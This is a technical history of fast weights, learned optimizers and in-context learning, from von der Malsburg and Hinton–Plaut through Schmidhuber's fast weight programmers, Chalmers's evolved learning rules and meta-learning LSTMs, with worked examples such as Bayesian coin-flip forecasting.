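# A history of fast weights, learned optimizers and in-context learning

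## What it means for a network to learn without changing its weights

Fast weights, learned optimizers and in-context learning all involve a neural network that learns at two speeds. Engineers first train the network slowly on many examples. This training gives the network a procedure for learning more while it is in use, often from a handful of examples. In several of these methods, the fast learning does not change the network's weights (its stored connection strengths), even though learning in a neural network ordinarily means adjusting them.

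### Weights, activations and attention

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The connection strengths are the network's *weights*, and the numbers the units output for a given input are its *activations*. Giving the network a new input changes its activations but not its weights.

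Training sets the weights, usually by *gradient descent*. A program runs the network on some examples and scores its errors with a formula called the loss. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with new examples. When training ends, engineers normally freeze the weights and put the network to use.

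Text, speech and coin flips arrive one item after another, and a network that handles them needs some memory of what came before. A *recurrent network* carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. At every step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input, using the same weights each time. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that after training, the hidden state is the only part of the network that changes over time, so it must hold all of the network's short-term memory. A common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has extra units called gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

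The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a growing record in place of a state of fixed size. For each item it multiplies the input by three weight matrices and so obtains three vectors: a *key*, under which it files the item, a *value*, which is the content it files, and a *query*, which it compares with all the keys filed so far. The comparison is *attention*:

y = V softmax(Kᵀq)

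The columns of K and V are the stored keys and values, and q is the current query. The product Kᵀq gives one similarity score for each stored key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the highest scores. The output y is the average of the stored values, weighted by those shares. The three weight matrices stay fixed during use, while the store of keys and values grows. The network computes these keys and values afresh for every input, so they are activations.

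### Two loops, and three places to keep what they learn

An agent trained to find rewards in a single maze learns the solution to that maze. If it trains on a broad class of mazes, it learns a general strategy for exploring new ones, as Ortega, Wang and colleagues explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). This is *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, and it has two loops. The *outer loop* is the slow training process that adjusts the weights across all the tasks. The *inner loop* is whatever the network does within one task to get better at it. In the purest case, nobody writes the inner loop. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) treats even an untrained recurrent network as a kind of random learning algorithm, which the outer loop makes useful.

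An inner loop needs feedback, and Irie and Gershman distinguish two ways to supply it. The engineer can give the network each new question along with the right answer to the previous one, or give it solved examples followed by a question without its answer. Next-word prediction has the first form automatically, because the word that actually follows is also the network's next input.

The network has to store what the inner loop learns for as long as the task lasts. Activations are the obvious place because they change at every step, but they hold little. A recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units has only 1,000 numbers to hold everything about the sequence so far. The ordinary weights, or *slow weights*, have far more room, with a million numbers in the connections among those units alone. But training typically updates them only at the end of a sequence, and using them for the inner loop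 means continuing to train the network after release. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) describes a "third form of memory" between the two. *Fast weights* are connection strengths that change while the network is still processing a sequence. They have the capacity of a weight matrix and nearly the speed of activations. In the paper's design, they also fade by a fixed proportion at each step, so recent events have the most influence.

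### A network that learns the bias of a coin

Learning that happens only in the activations is the hardest case to picture. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with 20 memory cells, to predict coin flips. Each training sequence was ten flips of a new coin, and the network received the flips but not the coin's bias. Before each flip, the network output a probability of heads. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome.

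Facts about any one coin are of no use to the outer loop here, because the next sequence brings a different coin. What does lower the loss is a good rule for turning the flips so far into a forecast. Suppose that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and that a coin has shown seven heads in ten flips. A coin whose chance of heads is θ produces that exact run with probability θ⁷(1−θ)³. By Bayes' rule these probabilities are also the right relative weights for the different values of θ after the ten flips. The average of θ under those weights is the best forecast:

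(heads + 1) / (flips + 2) = (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

The rule treats the coin as if it had already landed once on each side. It therefore gives 1/2 before any flips, and the two imagined flips matter less as real ones accumulate. Gradient descent pushes the network toward this rule because the logarithmic loss is lowest when the forecast equals the actual frequency of heads. Over many random coins, for example, those that land heads seven times in ten flips land heads on the next flip about two-thirds of the time.

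The rule requires only two running totals, which a hidden state can hold. The weights encode how to update the totals and how to turn them into a probability. The hidden state encodes the totals themselves, 7 heads and 3 tails. Another head would move the forecast to 9/13, about 0.69, and a tail would move it to 8/13, about 0.62. Neither update changes the weights. Clearing the hidden state returns the forecast to 1/2 and erases everything the network had learned about this coin's bias, but leaves its ability to learn about coins intact.

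Trained networks come close to this picture. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the memory states of their LSTM along the two directions in which they varied most, the plot closely resembled the lattice of head and tail counts that the theory predicts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, ran a larger test on tasks that included coin flips, with sequences of 20 observations and ten training runs per task. The networks' forecasts were virtually indistinguishable from those of the ideal rule, but their internal states matched it less closely. A pure counter is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, whereas the LSTM may be in different states, and Mikulik and colleagues note that training does not reward it for discarding the extra detail. Saying that the hidden state counts heads and tails therefore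 describes the information it carries accurately but somewhat idealizes its form.

The slow weights hold the prior as well as the arithmetic. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one two-layer transformer on coins of every bias and another only on coins with a heads probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If only those two biases are possible, the best forecast after seven heads in ten flips is a probability of about 0.80 that the next flip is heads, because a bias of 0.8 is then 256 times as likely as a bias of 0.2. On new sequences from such coins, the specialized transformer's total logarithmic loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the general one's. The difference between the ideal rules for the two kinds of training was 2.290 bits.

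The assumption behind this kind of advantage causes lasting errors when it is wrong. On a fair coin, the predictions of the ideal rule for the two-bias prior would keep swinging between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 as heads or tails took the lead, and would never settle at 1/2. Feder and Urbanke measured the same type of failure in a harder task. They trained a transformer on symbols that each stood for a pair of independent sequences, then shuffled the labels. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's excess loss was still 2.309 bits per prediction, compared with 2.299 for an ideal rule with the same mistaken assumption. More evidence could not correct the error because the assumption was stored in the slow weights, which the inner loop could not change.

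Language models have had no such controlled training on coin flips, and their results are mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) concludes that they carry out implicit Bayesian modelling in simple cases, and suggests that weaker results in complex settings may come from poor priors rather than faulty updating. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *BayesBench*. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion weights each, up to 100 flips in a running conversation and compared the forecasts with (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The forecasts moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of larger models often moved too far toward 0 or 1. Part of the discrepancy came from the conversational format, especially in the smaller models. A poor prior does not easily explain the rest, at least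 late in a run, because a prior that leaves every bias possible loses its influence as flips accumulate.

The phrase "no weight moved" needs a qualification. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that a transformer block processing a prompt gives exactly the output it would give without the prompt if the weights of its feed-forward layer, the layer after attention, were first changed in a small, specific way. The stored weights never actually change, but the result means that "learning in the activations" and "learning in the weights" can describe the same computation. Anyone who relies heavily on the distinction should therefore specify which numbers the machine overwrites.

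### Five terms that overlap

A *learned optimizer* is a trained network that replaces a hand-written rule, such as gradient descent, for updating another network's weights. *Meta-reinforcement learning* uses rewards to train an agent on many tasks until it can learn a new task from its own rewards with its weights fixed. In the bandit problems of Mikulik and colleagues, for instance, the agent faces two levers with unknown payoffs and has to find the better one while it plays. In *in-context learning*, a sequence model improves at a task using examples in its input, while its slow weights stay fixed. Formal work has often tied the term to transformers, but *Nested Learning* (2025) applies it to any model that adapts to a given context, which would include the coin-flipping LSTM. A *test-time training layer* has a small model as its internal state and takes an explicit learning step on each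 input. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

| Term | What changes during use | Who wrote the inner objective | Was the inner learning intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | The weights of a second network | People: it is the second network's loss | Yes |
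| Meta-reinforcement learning | The agent's activations | People wrote the reward; training shaped what the agent pursues within a task | Yes |
| In-context learning | Activations, including stored keys and values | Nobody directly; people wrote the training loss | Yes in models trained for it; in language models it can arise from next-word prediction alone |
| Test-time training layer | Fast weights, namely the small model inside the layer | People chose the form of the loss; the slow weights shape its inputs and targets | Yes |
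| Mesa-optimizer | The definition leaves this open | Nobody: training found it | Not necessarily |

A system can belong to more than one row. The coin predictor learns in context, but whether it is also a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as optimization, which is disputed. Hubinger and colleagues require a search through possible options, and a network that only counts and divides does not search. Irie and Gershman use "mesa-optimizer" more broadly, to include fast-weight layers whose update rule lowers a local loss. An engineer chose that rule, however, whereas Hubinger and colleagues have in mind an objective that the programmers did not specify. They also set aside learned optimizers that were built deliberately, because optimization is the task those systems were given.

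The table's column on intention is the least certain. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can begin "spontaneously", without anyone dividing the data into tasks. They assume a network with a finite number of memory states and an endless stream of data. Such a network must return to some memory state again and again. Each stretch between two visits starts from the same memory, but the source of the data may be in a different condition. Each stretch therefore works like a separate task, and ordinary training on the stream becomes meta-learning. They show that this can happen, but not how much it matters in a system of realistic size. They add that if it does happen, engineers cannot easily control what the network learns to learn.

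This raises two questions about the history of these systems. The first is what was new at each step, given that a hidden state, a matrix of fast weights and a language model's context can all serve the same purpose as one pair of running totals. The second is which worries returned. These include what objective a learning procedure has when nobody wrote it, whether it works outside the conditions it was trained in, and whether people can test, inspect and limit it.

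## Fast weights, 1981 to 1993

In their 1943 paper introducing the mathematical neuron, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts considered networks with "alterable synapses", or connections that change, and argued that loops of fixed connections could replace them. Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections*, identify this substitution as the principle behind the standard recurrent network, which keeps its connections fixed and holds short-term memory in circulating activity. By the early 1980s, some researchers considered the fixed connections a defect.

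### The complaint about fixed connections

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that the brain theory of the time could not express relations between active cells. Suppose a network has one cell each for red, blue, square and circle, and all four are active. The pattern of activity is the same for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle, so something besides the activity has to record which properties belong to the same object.

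Von der Malsburg's remedy was "synaptic modulation", in which connections switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, depending on correlations in the fine timing of the signals. This switching provides short-term memory, while slower, more lasting changes to the connections provide long-term memory. He also expected less interference between memories, because momentarily useless connections would be switched off. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, describe such a connection's effective strength as a slow weight multiplied by a fast one. Multiplication can switch off or restore a connection that slow learning has already built, but it cannot create one where the slow weight is zero.

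Jerome Feldman made a related proposal in 1982 under the name "dynamic connections". Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, credit von der Malsburg and Feldman with showing that rapidly changing weights can bind several properties into one whole, or find an approximate match between two structured domains. They suggest that a network could also use fast weights to store a new association after a single presentation, if it needed the association only briefly. It could also interrupt one procedure to run another on the same units, using the fast weights to hold the first procedure's variables and the point it had reached, so that the network could resume it afterwards.

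### Two weights on every connection

Hinton and Plaut gave each connection a slow weight and a fast weight and added them together:

effective weight = slow weight + fast weight

Ordinary gradient descent trained both the slow and the fast weights. The network uses only the sum of the two weights on each connection, so both receive the same error gradient. They behave differently because their learning rates differ and because each fast weight shrinks by a fixed fraction after every update. That fraction was 1% in the experiment, so a fast weight that receives no further gradient falls to about 37% of its size after 100 updates.

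The experiment tested whether fast weights could restore memories that later learning had damaged. The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Hinton and Plaut trained it to associate 100 random strings of ten binary digits with 100 other random strings. It took 1,300 passes through the set for the network to learn them perfectly. By then the errors were tiny, the fast weights had decayed almost to zero, and the slow weights held all the knowledge. Hinton and Plaut then trained the network on five new random associations for 400 passes without rehearsing the original 100, which degraded the old memories. Finally, they retrained it on only 50 of the original 100. In the early passes, the 50 associations they left out improved almost as much as the 50 they rehearsed. The result held even when they rehearsed only ten.

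This seems surprising, since the associations were random and one contains no information about another. But each association is stored across many connections that it shares with the others. Rehearsing some associations moves the shared weights back toward their old values, which also suited the unrehearsed ones.

Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, with no hidden units and inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. After random noise has disturbed the weights, a small retraining step on one association improves another, on average, a quarter as much as a step on that other association would. If 50 associations are retrained, each gains 1 from its own step and 0.25 from each of the other 49, for a total of 13.25. Each association outside the set gains 0.25 from each of the 50, for a total of 12.5 and a ratio of about 0.94. With ten retrained, the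 totals are 3.25 and 2.5, a ratio of about 0.77. These ratios apply only at the start of retraining, and the effect then weakens. They agreed well with simulations of networks without hidden units, but are only a guide for the larger network in the main experiment.

Hinton and Plaut point out that the recovery also happens without fast weights, in a network with a single weight on each connection. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had described this in 1986. Fast weights make the recovery temporary. They cancel the changes that the five new associations made to the slow weights, and as the fast weights decay, the new associations return undamaged.

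As Irie and Gershman observe, Hinton and Plaut ran the same learning algorithm at two speeds. The network itself did not determine how its fast weights changed. The algorithm also needs the correct answer for every change it makes to either the fast or the slow weights, so the network could not have stored anything from a stream of inputs without answers.

### A network that programs another network

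Jürgen Schmidhuber, working at the Technical University of Munich, supplied the missing part in a technical report of March 1991. A journal article followed in 1992. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, sets out the same system for a conference audience. It consists of two networks without loops, and both receive the current input. The fast network produces the system's output, while the slow network produces changes to the fast network's weights. One time step goes as follows:

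1. The fast network computes its output, using the fast weights as the previous step left them.
2. The slow network computes two lists of numbers from the input. The FROM list has one number for each unit where a fast connection starts, and the TO list has one for each unit where a fast connection ends.
3. For every fast connection, the system multiplies the FROM number at its start by the TO number at its end. It adds the product to that connection's fast weight.
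4. A squashing function keeps the new fast weight within bounds.

In today's vocabulary the FROM list is a key, k, and the TO list is a value, v. The table of all their products is the *outer product* of the two vectors. Without the squashing function, the update is the *outer product rule*:

W_new = W_old + v kᵀ

The fast network reads the memory by multiplying its weights W by a query vector q, as any simple layer does, to produce the output Wq. In the 1991 system, the query was just the fast network's current input.

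Nobody tells the slow network what to write. The only error signal comes from the fast network's output, possibly many steps after the write that caused the error. Gradient descent can still train the slow network, because every operation between the write and the error is smooth enough for the chain rule of calculus to connect them. For each pair of one slow weight and one fast weight, Schmidhuber's algorithm keeps a running number, p. It measures how much a small change in the slow weight would have altered the fast weight through all the writes so far. Under the plain outer product rule, p has a simple update:

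p_new = p_old + (effect of the slow weight on the latest write)

At each step the algorithm multiplies p by the effect of that fast weight on the current error. The sum of these products over all the fast weights gives the direction in which to change the slow weight.

With plain addition, an old write keeps its full influence. Irie and Schmidhuber consider this an advantage over standard recurrent networks, in which the error signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. The 1991 squashing function reduces this advantage because its slope multiplies p at every step and is close to zero when a weight is near either bound.

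Hinton and Plaut had used gradient descent to set the fast weights, whereas Schmidhuber used it to train a slow network that sets them. Once trained, the slow network can change the fast weights in response to inputs alone, without being given correct answers.

Parts of the design were older. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the general equation for updating the fast weights was essentially the same as one Knut Möller and Sebastian Thrun had published in 1990, and presents the exact gradient method for changing inputs and outputs as the new contribution. Memories built from outer products date back to work by Karl Steinbuch in 1961 and Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. Schlag and colleagues explain that those systems used a fixed rule to associate patterns that people supplied. They write that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to compute rapid changes to another network's weights.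 Schmidhuber is one of the three researchers making this claim, but it is narrow enough to be consistent with the debt to Möller and Thrun.

Training determined which keys and values the slow network produced, but Schmidhuber chose the rule that combined them. The fast-learning procedure was therefore partly learned and partly designed. In the coin-flipping LSTM, by contrast, training shaped the whole update within a general-purpose architecture.

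### Why two vectors are better than a matrix

Schmidhuber also tried giving the slow network one output for every fast weight, but this makes the slow network much larger. A fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections, so the slow network would need a million outputs. With the FROM and TO lists, it needs only 2,000. If the slow network is a single layer with 1,000 inputs of its own, that means a billion slow weights instead of two million.

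Using an outer product limits what the slow network can do in one step. Every row of an outer product is a multiple of the same key, so each step writes a single association. Building an arbitrary 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can therefore take 1,000 steps. This matters little for a memory that receives its contents one item at a time. Irie and Gershman consider the outer product more practical than the alternatives, which include generating a compressed version of the weights and changing only a few of them.

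### A flip-flop and a parked car

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments for the 1991 paper. In the first, the system received an endless random stream of the events A, B and C. Its output had to switch on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A, and stay off otherwise. Any number of other events could come between an A and the next B, and the program never reset the networks.

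One fast weight is enough for this task, namely the connection from the input unit for B to the output. When A arrives, the slow network raises that weight to nearly 1. The next B then switches the output on, and the slow network lowers the weight again straight afterwards, so a further B has no effect. The squashing function preserves the weight in the meantime:

w_new = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w_old + change − 0.5)))

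If the slow network makes no change, a weight near 1 settles at about 0.993 and a weight near 0 settles at about 0.007. A single connection can therefore store one bit through any number of irrelevant events. The 1992 article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* presents this as the method's potential advantage, because one weight may be able to store what would otherwise require a whole unit.

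Schmidhuber counted the task as solved when the error stayed at or below 0.05 for 100 steps in a row. The version with one output per fast weight solved it within 300 steps, and the version with FROM and TO lists within 800. The two versions used different learning rates, so these figures are not directly comparable.

The other experiment concerned a driver who has to remember where the car is. The driver parks in one of three slots, sees the slot's name for one time step, and leaves on business, with a one-in-four chance of finishing at each step. Three input units signalled the slots to the slow network, and three more switched on and off at random as a distraction. The fast network had one input, labelled WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?, and three outputs, one for each slot. During training the question came up at random moments, together with the right answer whenever the car was parked. Within 6,000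 steps the slow network had learned to create a strong temporary connection from the question to the correct slot. This is a small case of the binding that von der Malsburg had found missing, with the car's location as the variable and the slot as its value.

Both experiments show that a network can learn to use fast weights as memory, but they provide little evidence about the outer product. The paper reports the parking result only for the version with one output per fast weight. In both tasks, the fast network had just three connections, so the FROM and TO lists would have needed four numbers in total to specify three weight changes. The slow network also kept learning throughout, and the paper reports no trials with its weights frozen or with delays longer than those in training.

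### What happens when keys are similar

A memory with two inputs and one output is enough to show a weakness of the outer product rule. Its two fast weights start at (0, 0). To store the value 3 under the key (1, 0), the rule adds 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). To store the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), it adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The weights are now (6, 4).

To read a key, multiply it by the memory entry by entry and add up the results:

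- The key (1, 0) gives 6 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 6, although the stored value was 3.
- The key (0.6, 0.8) gives 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.8, although the stored value was 5.

The errors occur because the keys overlap. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product, which measures their similarity, is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Each reading therefore returns the right value plus 0.6 times the other value, which gives 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6 for the first key and 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.8 for the second. If the second key were (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the memory would be (3, 5) and both readings would be exact.

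A slow network can learn to produce keys at right angles to each other, but Schlag and colleagues note that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d such keys. A memory with more associations than that will make retrieval errors. Replacing a value is also hard, because the rule adds each new value regardless of what is already stored. Storing 3 under (1, 0) and later 4 under the same key gives a reading of 7.

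Overlap between patterns corrupts exact records, but it also lets learning carry over to related cases. Hinton and Plaut's old memories recovered together because random inputs of zeros and ones have many active units in common. When the inputs average zero instead, random patterns in a large network are nearly at right angles to each other, and rehearsing one association barely affects any other single association.

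### The recurrent version of 1993

Schmidhuber's next version, described in *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (1993), added recurrent connections. The aim was to have fewer trained weights for each variable that changes as the network runs. A standard recurrent network with 1,000 units has about 1,000 trained weights for each number in its hidden state. If a slow layer with two million weights controls a million fast weights, there are only two trained weights for each fast weight. According to Irie and Gershman, the 1993 network used its hidden state as both key and value, so what it wrote could depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. By then Schmidhuber was also working on a network that changes its own weights.

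The 1993 paper described fast weights as "internal spotlights of attention". The metaphor fits because a large fast weight passes a signal on strongly and a small one nearly blocks it, so a network that writes its own fast weights controls which internal signals have an effect. akmaier notes in *Five Months in Munich* that the terms "linear attention" and "linear Transformer" became common only much later. Schlag and colleagues eventually showed that the outer product rule computes the same thing as a transformer's attention without the softmax. How much credit the early papers deserve for the transformer is still disputed.

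### Why few people took it up

Little practical work on fast weights followed until the 2010s. Schmidhuber recalls in a retrospective, *The Deep Learning Artificial Neural Networks (NNs)*, that few people were interested in the laboratory's work of 1990 and 1991 as a whole. His recollection does not explain why fast weights in particular attracted so little attention, but the papers on them suggest some reasons.

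Schmidhuber's training algorithm needs a lot of computation and memory for large networks. It keeps a separate number, p, for every pair of a slow and a fast weight, and updates all of them at each step. This is easy with three fast weights, but a million fast weights and two million slow ones require two trillion numbers per step. Schmidhuber also described a less demanding method, which records the whole sequence and then works backwards through it. In its simplest form, this method stores a copy of the fast weights from every step, which for a million fast weights and 1,000 steps comes to a billion numbers. Irie and Gershman warn that such storage can easily exceed the memory of modern graphics processors. Later researchers avoided storing every copy by using the plain additive rule, which lets a program recover the previous fast weights by subtracting the latest outer product.

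The early experiments also gave other researchers little reason to accept these drawbacks. The flip-flop task came from a 1989 paper on recurrent networks by Ronald Williams and David Zipser, and the 1991 paper does not compare the two approaches on speed or accuracy. Fast weights could in principle provide far more memory for a given number of units, but this advantage grows with the size of the network, and larger networks took more computation to train.

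## Learning to learn, 1987 to 2003

In the fast weight programmer of 1991, training determined what the slow network wrote into memory, but Schmidhuber chose the rule for writing it. In other work of the period, researchers searched for the learning rule itself. Some evolved or trained it as a short formula. Others trained recurrent networks to learn while all their weights stayed constant, and Schmidhuber designed systems that could revise their own ways of learning.

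### Searching for a learning rule

The earliest and most ambitious of these projects was Schmidhuber's (1987) diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*. Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms could capture the essence of learning, so a learning system should divide every problem into two, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Improving the strategies is also a problem, so the same division applies at every level. Schmidhuber (2020) recalls in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that one part of the thesis used genetic programming, which improves a population of computer programs by mutation, recombination and selection, to look for better methods of genetic programming. Another part introduced a small programming language that could extend itself. Schmidhuber conceded in the thesis that the experiments produced no concrete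 case of self-reference, and that the available computers were too weak to make one likely.

Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier pursued a narrower goal from 1990 onwards. Their paper *Learning a Synaptic Learning Rule* treats the rule for changing a connection as a function with adjustable parameters. Many neurons share this function, which uses only information available at the connection to remain biologically plausible. Gradient descent or a genetic algorithm can then search for good values of these parameters alone.

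David Chalmers, now better known as a philosopher of mind, ran an experiment simple enough to follow in detail. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used networks with a single layer of connections, leading from between two and seven inputs to one output. A learning rule could draw on four quantities at each connection: the current weight w, the input a, the network's output o and the target t. It combined these quantities and their products in pairs:

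change in w = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

A string of 35 bits specified the eleven numbers k₀ to k₁₀. Chalmers began with 40 random strings. To score a string, the program gave a network with random weights a task, applied the rule during ten passes through the task's examples, and measured how closely the network's outputs then matched the targets. It averaged the results over 20 tasks. A score of 50% meant no learning. Strings with higher scores left more copies in the next generation, and the program swapped segments between these copies and flipped a few bits at random. A run lasted 1,000 generations, so the program examined at most about 40,000 of the roughly 34 billion possible strings.

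The best rules from ten runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with a mean of 92.3%. Two runs arrived at the *delta rule*, a standard method that Chalmers already knew to be good for such networks. In one of them it took this form:

change in w = 4a(t − o)

The delta rule changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error, t − o, so it makes no change once the output is correct. If a fast weight memory returns 3 for a key and the new value is 4, the delta rule would add only the missing 1, avoiding the outer product rule's error. Two more of Chalmers's runs produced close variants of the delta rule, including the highest-scoring rule, 8(a − 0.5)(t − o). When an input is 0, the delta rule does not change that input's connection, but this variant changes it in the opposite direction to the connections whose input is 1.

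Chalmers then tested the evolved rules on ten new tasks. The rules averaged 91.9%, almost the same as the 92.3% on the 20 tasks used to evolve them. Rules evolved on a single task averaged 89.7% on that task but 53% on new ones, which is barely above chance. For rules evolved on about ten tasks, the two scores were close. Chalmers concluded that a sufficiently diverse environment produces general learning mechanisms. However, the new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones, since all of them were mappings that a single-layer network can represent.

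Chalmers acknowledged how much his design had helped. He wrote that it was "not entirely coincidental" that the formula could express the delta rule. Evolving backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in networks with several layers, would require either a highly complex coding or one rigged in advance to allow it. Bengio's group faced a similar restriction. *Use of Genetic Programming for the Search of a New Learning Rule* (1994) explains that their earlier methods required a fixed number of parameters and a rigid form. Genetic programming loosens this restriction because the formula can grow. The group also took up Chalmers's question about new tasks. *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1995) analyses how well a rule estimated on one set of tasks works on another, and supports the analysis with experiments.

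### Learning while every weight stays constant

All these rules worked by changing weights. In *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network with constant weights can approximate a learning algorithm that changes weights. The theorem covers most of the networks and algorithms in use at the time. They demonstrated it by converting a network that learned by backpropagation into one with fixed weights.

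Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, outline the conversion for a single connection. The learning rule computes a new weight from the old weight, the input, the output and the error. A large enough network with constant weights can approximate any such calculation, so it can perform this one. A loop carries the new weight back to the network, which uses it as the old weight at the next step. The original connection is replaced by a unit that multiplies the input by the weight circulating in the loop.

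Suppose the correct weight is 2, the input is always 1, and the rule removes half of the remaining error at each step. An ordinary weight that started at 0 would move to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. In the converted network, the signal in the loop takes these same values while the connection strengths stay fixed.

The loop has to preserve its signal between updates. According to Younger and colleagues, this requires a linear unit and a loop weight at or very close to 1. Younger, Conwell and Cotter had found evidence for this in experiments published in 1999. With a smaller loop weight, a stored value would fade step by step, as Hinton and Plaut's fast weights did.

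Cotter and Conwell's theorem shows that suitable weights exist for a known learning algorithm. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used ordinary training to find weights for algorithms that nobody had written, and reported the work in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* and the companion paper on backpropagation. They argue that a recurrent network with random weights is already "a very inefficient learning machine". Its errors vary smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can improve the learning procedure that the weights encode. This requires no special network components or changes to the training algorithm, but the training data must come from many functions instead of one.

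At each step, the network received two inputs and the correct answer for the previous step's inputs, and had to produce the answer for the current ones. If it had received the current answer, it could have copied it. The network could use the previous answer to measure the error in its last output, which is information that a learning algorithm needs. Schmidhuber makes the general point that a network without access to its own errors or rewards cannot learn a better way of using them.

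The researchers tried three families of functions. The Boolean family contains the 16 logical functions of two binary inputs, such as AND and XOR. The second family contains the functions that a single neuron with two inputs can compute when its weights lie between −1 and 1. The third contains the quadratic functions

y = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + f

with all six coefficients between −1 and 1. For the Boolean family, the training set held 100 sequences of 256 random examples, and each sequence used one function. Nothing in the input marked the change from one function to the next.

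| Functions | Hidden units in the LSTM | Examples per function | Training passes | Examples needed to learn a function | Mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 6 memory cells, 6 ordinary units | 256 | 800 | 10 | 0.0058 |
| Single neuron, short sequences | 6 memory cells, 6 ordinary units | 64 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.0008 |
| Single neuron, long sequences | 6 memory cells, 6 ordinary units | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.0025 |
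| Quadratic | 12 memory cells, 6 ordinary units, then a layer of 40 ordinary units | 100 | 25,000 | 35 | 0.00068 |

The outer loop processed about 20 million Boolean examples, after which the inner loop needed about ten to settle on a function. Ten is close to the minimum, because more than one function fits the evidence until all four possible inputs have appeared, which takes 8⅓ examples on average if the inputs are equally likely. However, the network was probably recognizing functions more than learning new ones, since 100 random sequences would almost certainly have included all 16 possible functions.

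The quadratic functions are a harder test because there are infinitely many of them. The error in the table corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.026, on targets that ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The network was accurate, but it needed about 35 examples, when six exact ones are normally enough to calculate the six coefficients by solving linear equations.

Only the LSTM succeeded on all three families. Younger and colleagues attribute this to two features of its memory cells that other recurrent networks lacked. Each cell has a linear loop with a weight of 1, as the fixed-weight construction requires, and an input gate that can block irrelevant signals.

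The researchers also looked at what the cells stored. The Boolean network used four cells as a binary code for the 16 functions. The single-neuron network stored three continuous values, matching the number of parameters that define each function. In the quadratic network, one signal was roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, and the researchers believed it gave early errors more influence. The ideal coin forecaster also responds less to each successive flip. After n flips, the next one moves its forecast by 1/(n + 3) of the difference between the outcome and the forecast.

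These observations do not fully explain the learned algorithms. Younger and colleagues warn that it is "very difficult to take apart a neural network" and extract the rules in its weights. They add that the Boolean code would work only for small sets of functions. Their test data came from the same families of functions as the training data, so the results do not show how the networks would handle other kinds of functions.

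### A network that can address its own weights

A fixed-weight network can change what it has stored but not the weights that encode its learning procedure. Schmidhuber's fast weight programmer had a similar restriction, because only gradient descent could alter its slow network. To remove this restriction, he designed what became known as the self-referential weight matrix, a single recurrent network that can read and change all its own weights, including those that control the reading and changing.

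Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, gives every connection a binary address. Some output units specify the address of a connection to read, and its weight arrives at a special input unit. Other output units specify an address m and a change Δ, and each weight then follows the rule

w_new = w_old + Δ · g(‖address of w − m‖²)

The function g is close to 1 when the address matches m and close to 0 otherwise, so the network can change one weight at a time. With binary addresses, 20 extra units are enough to address a million connections. Other input units feed the network's errors back to it. Because g is smooth, gradient descent can account for how the initial weights affect later errors through all the changes the network makes to itself.

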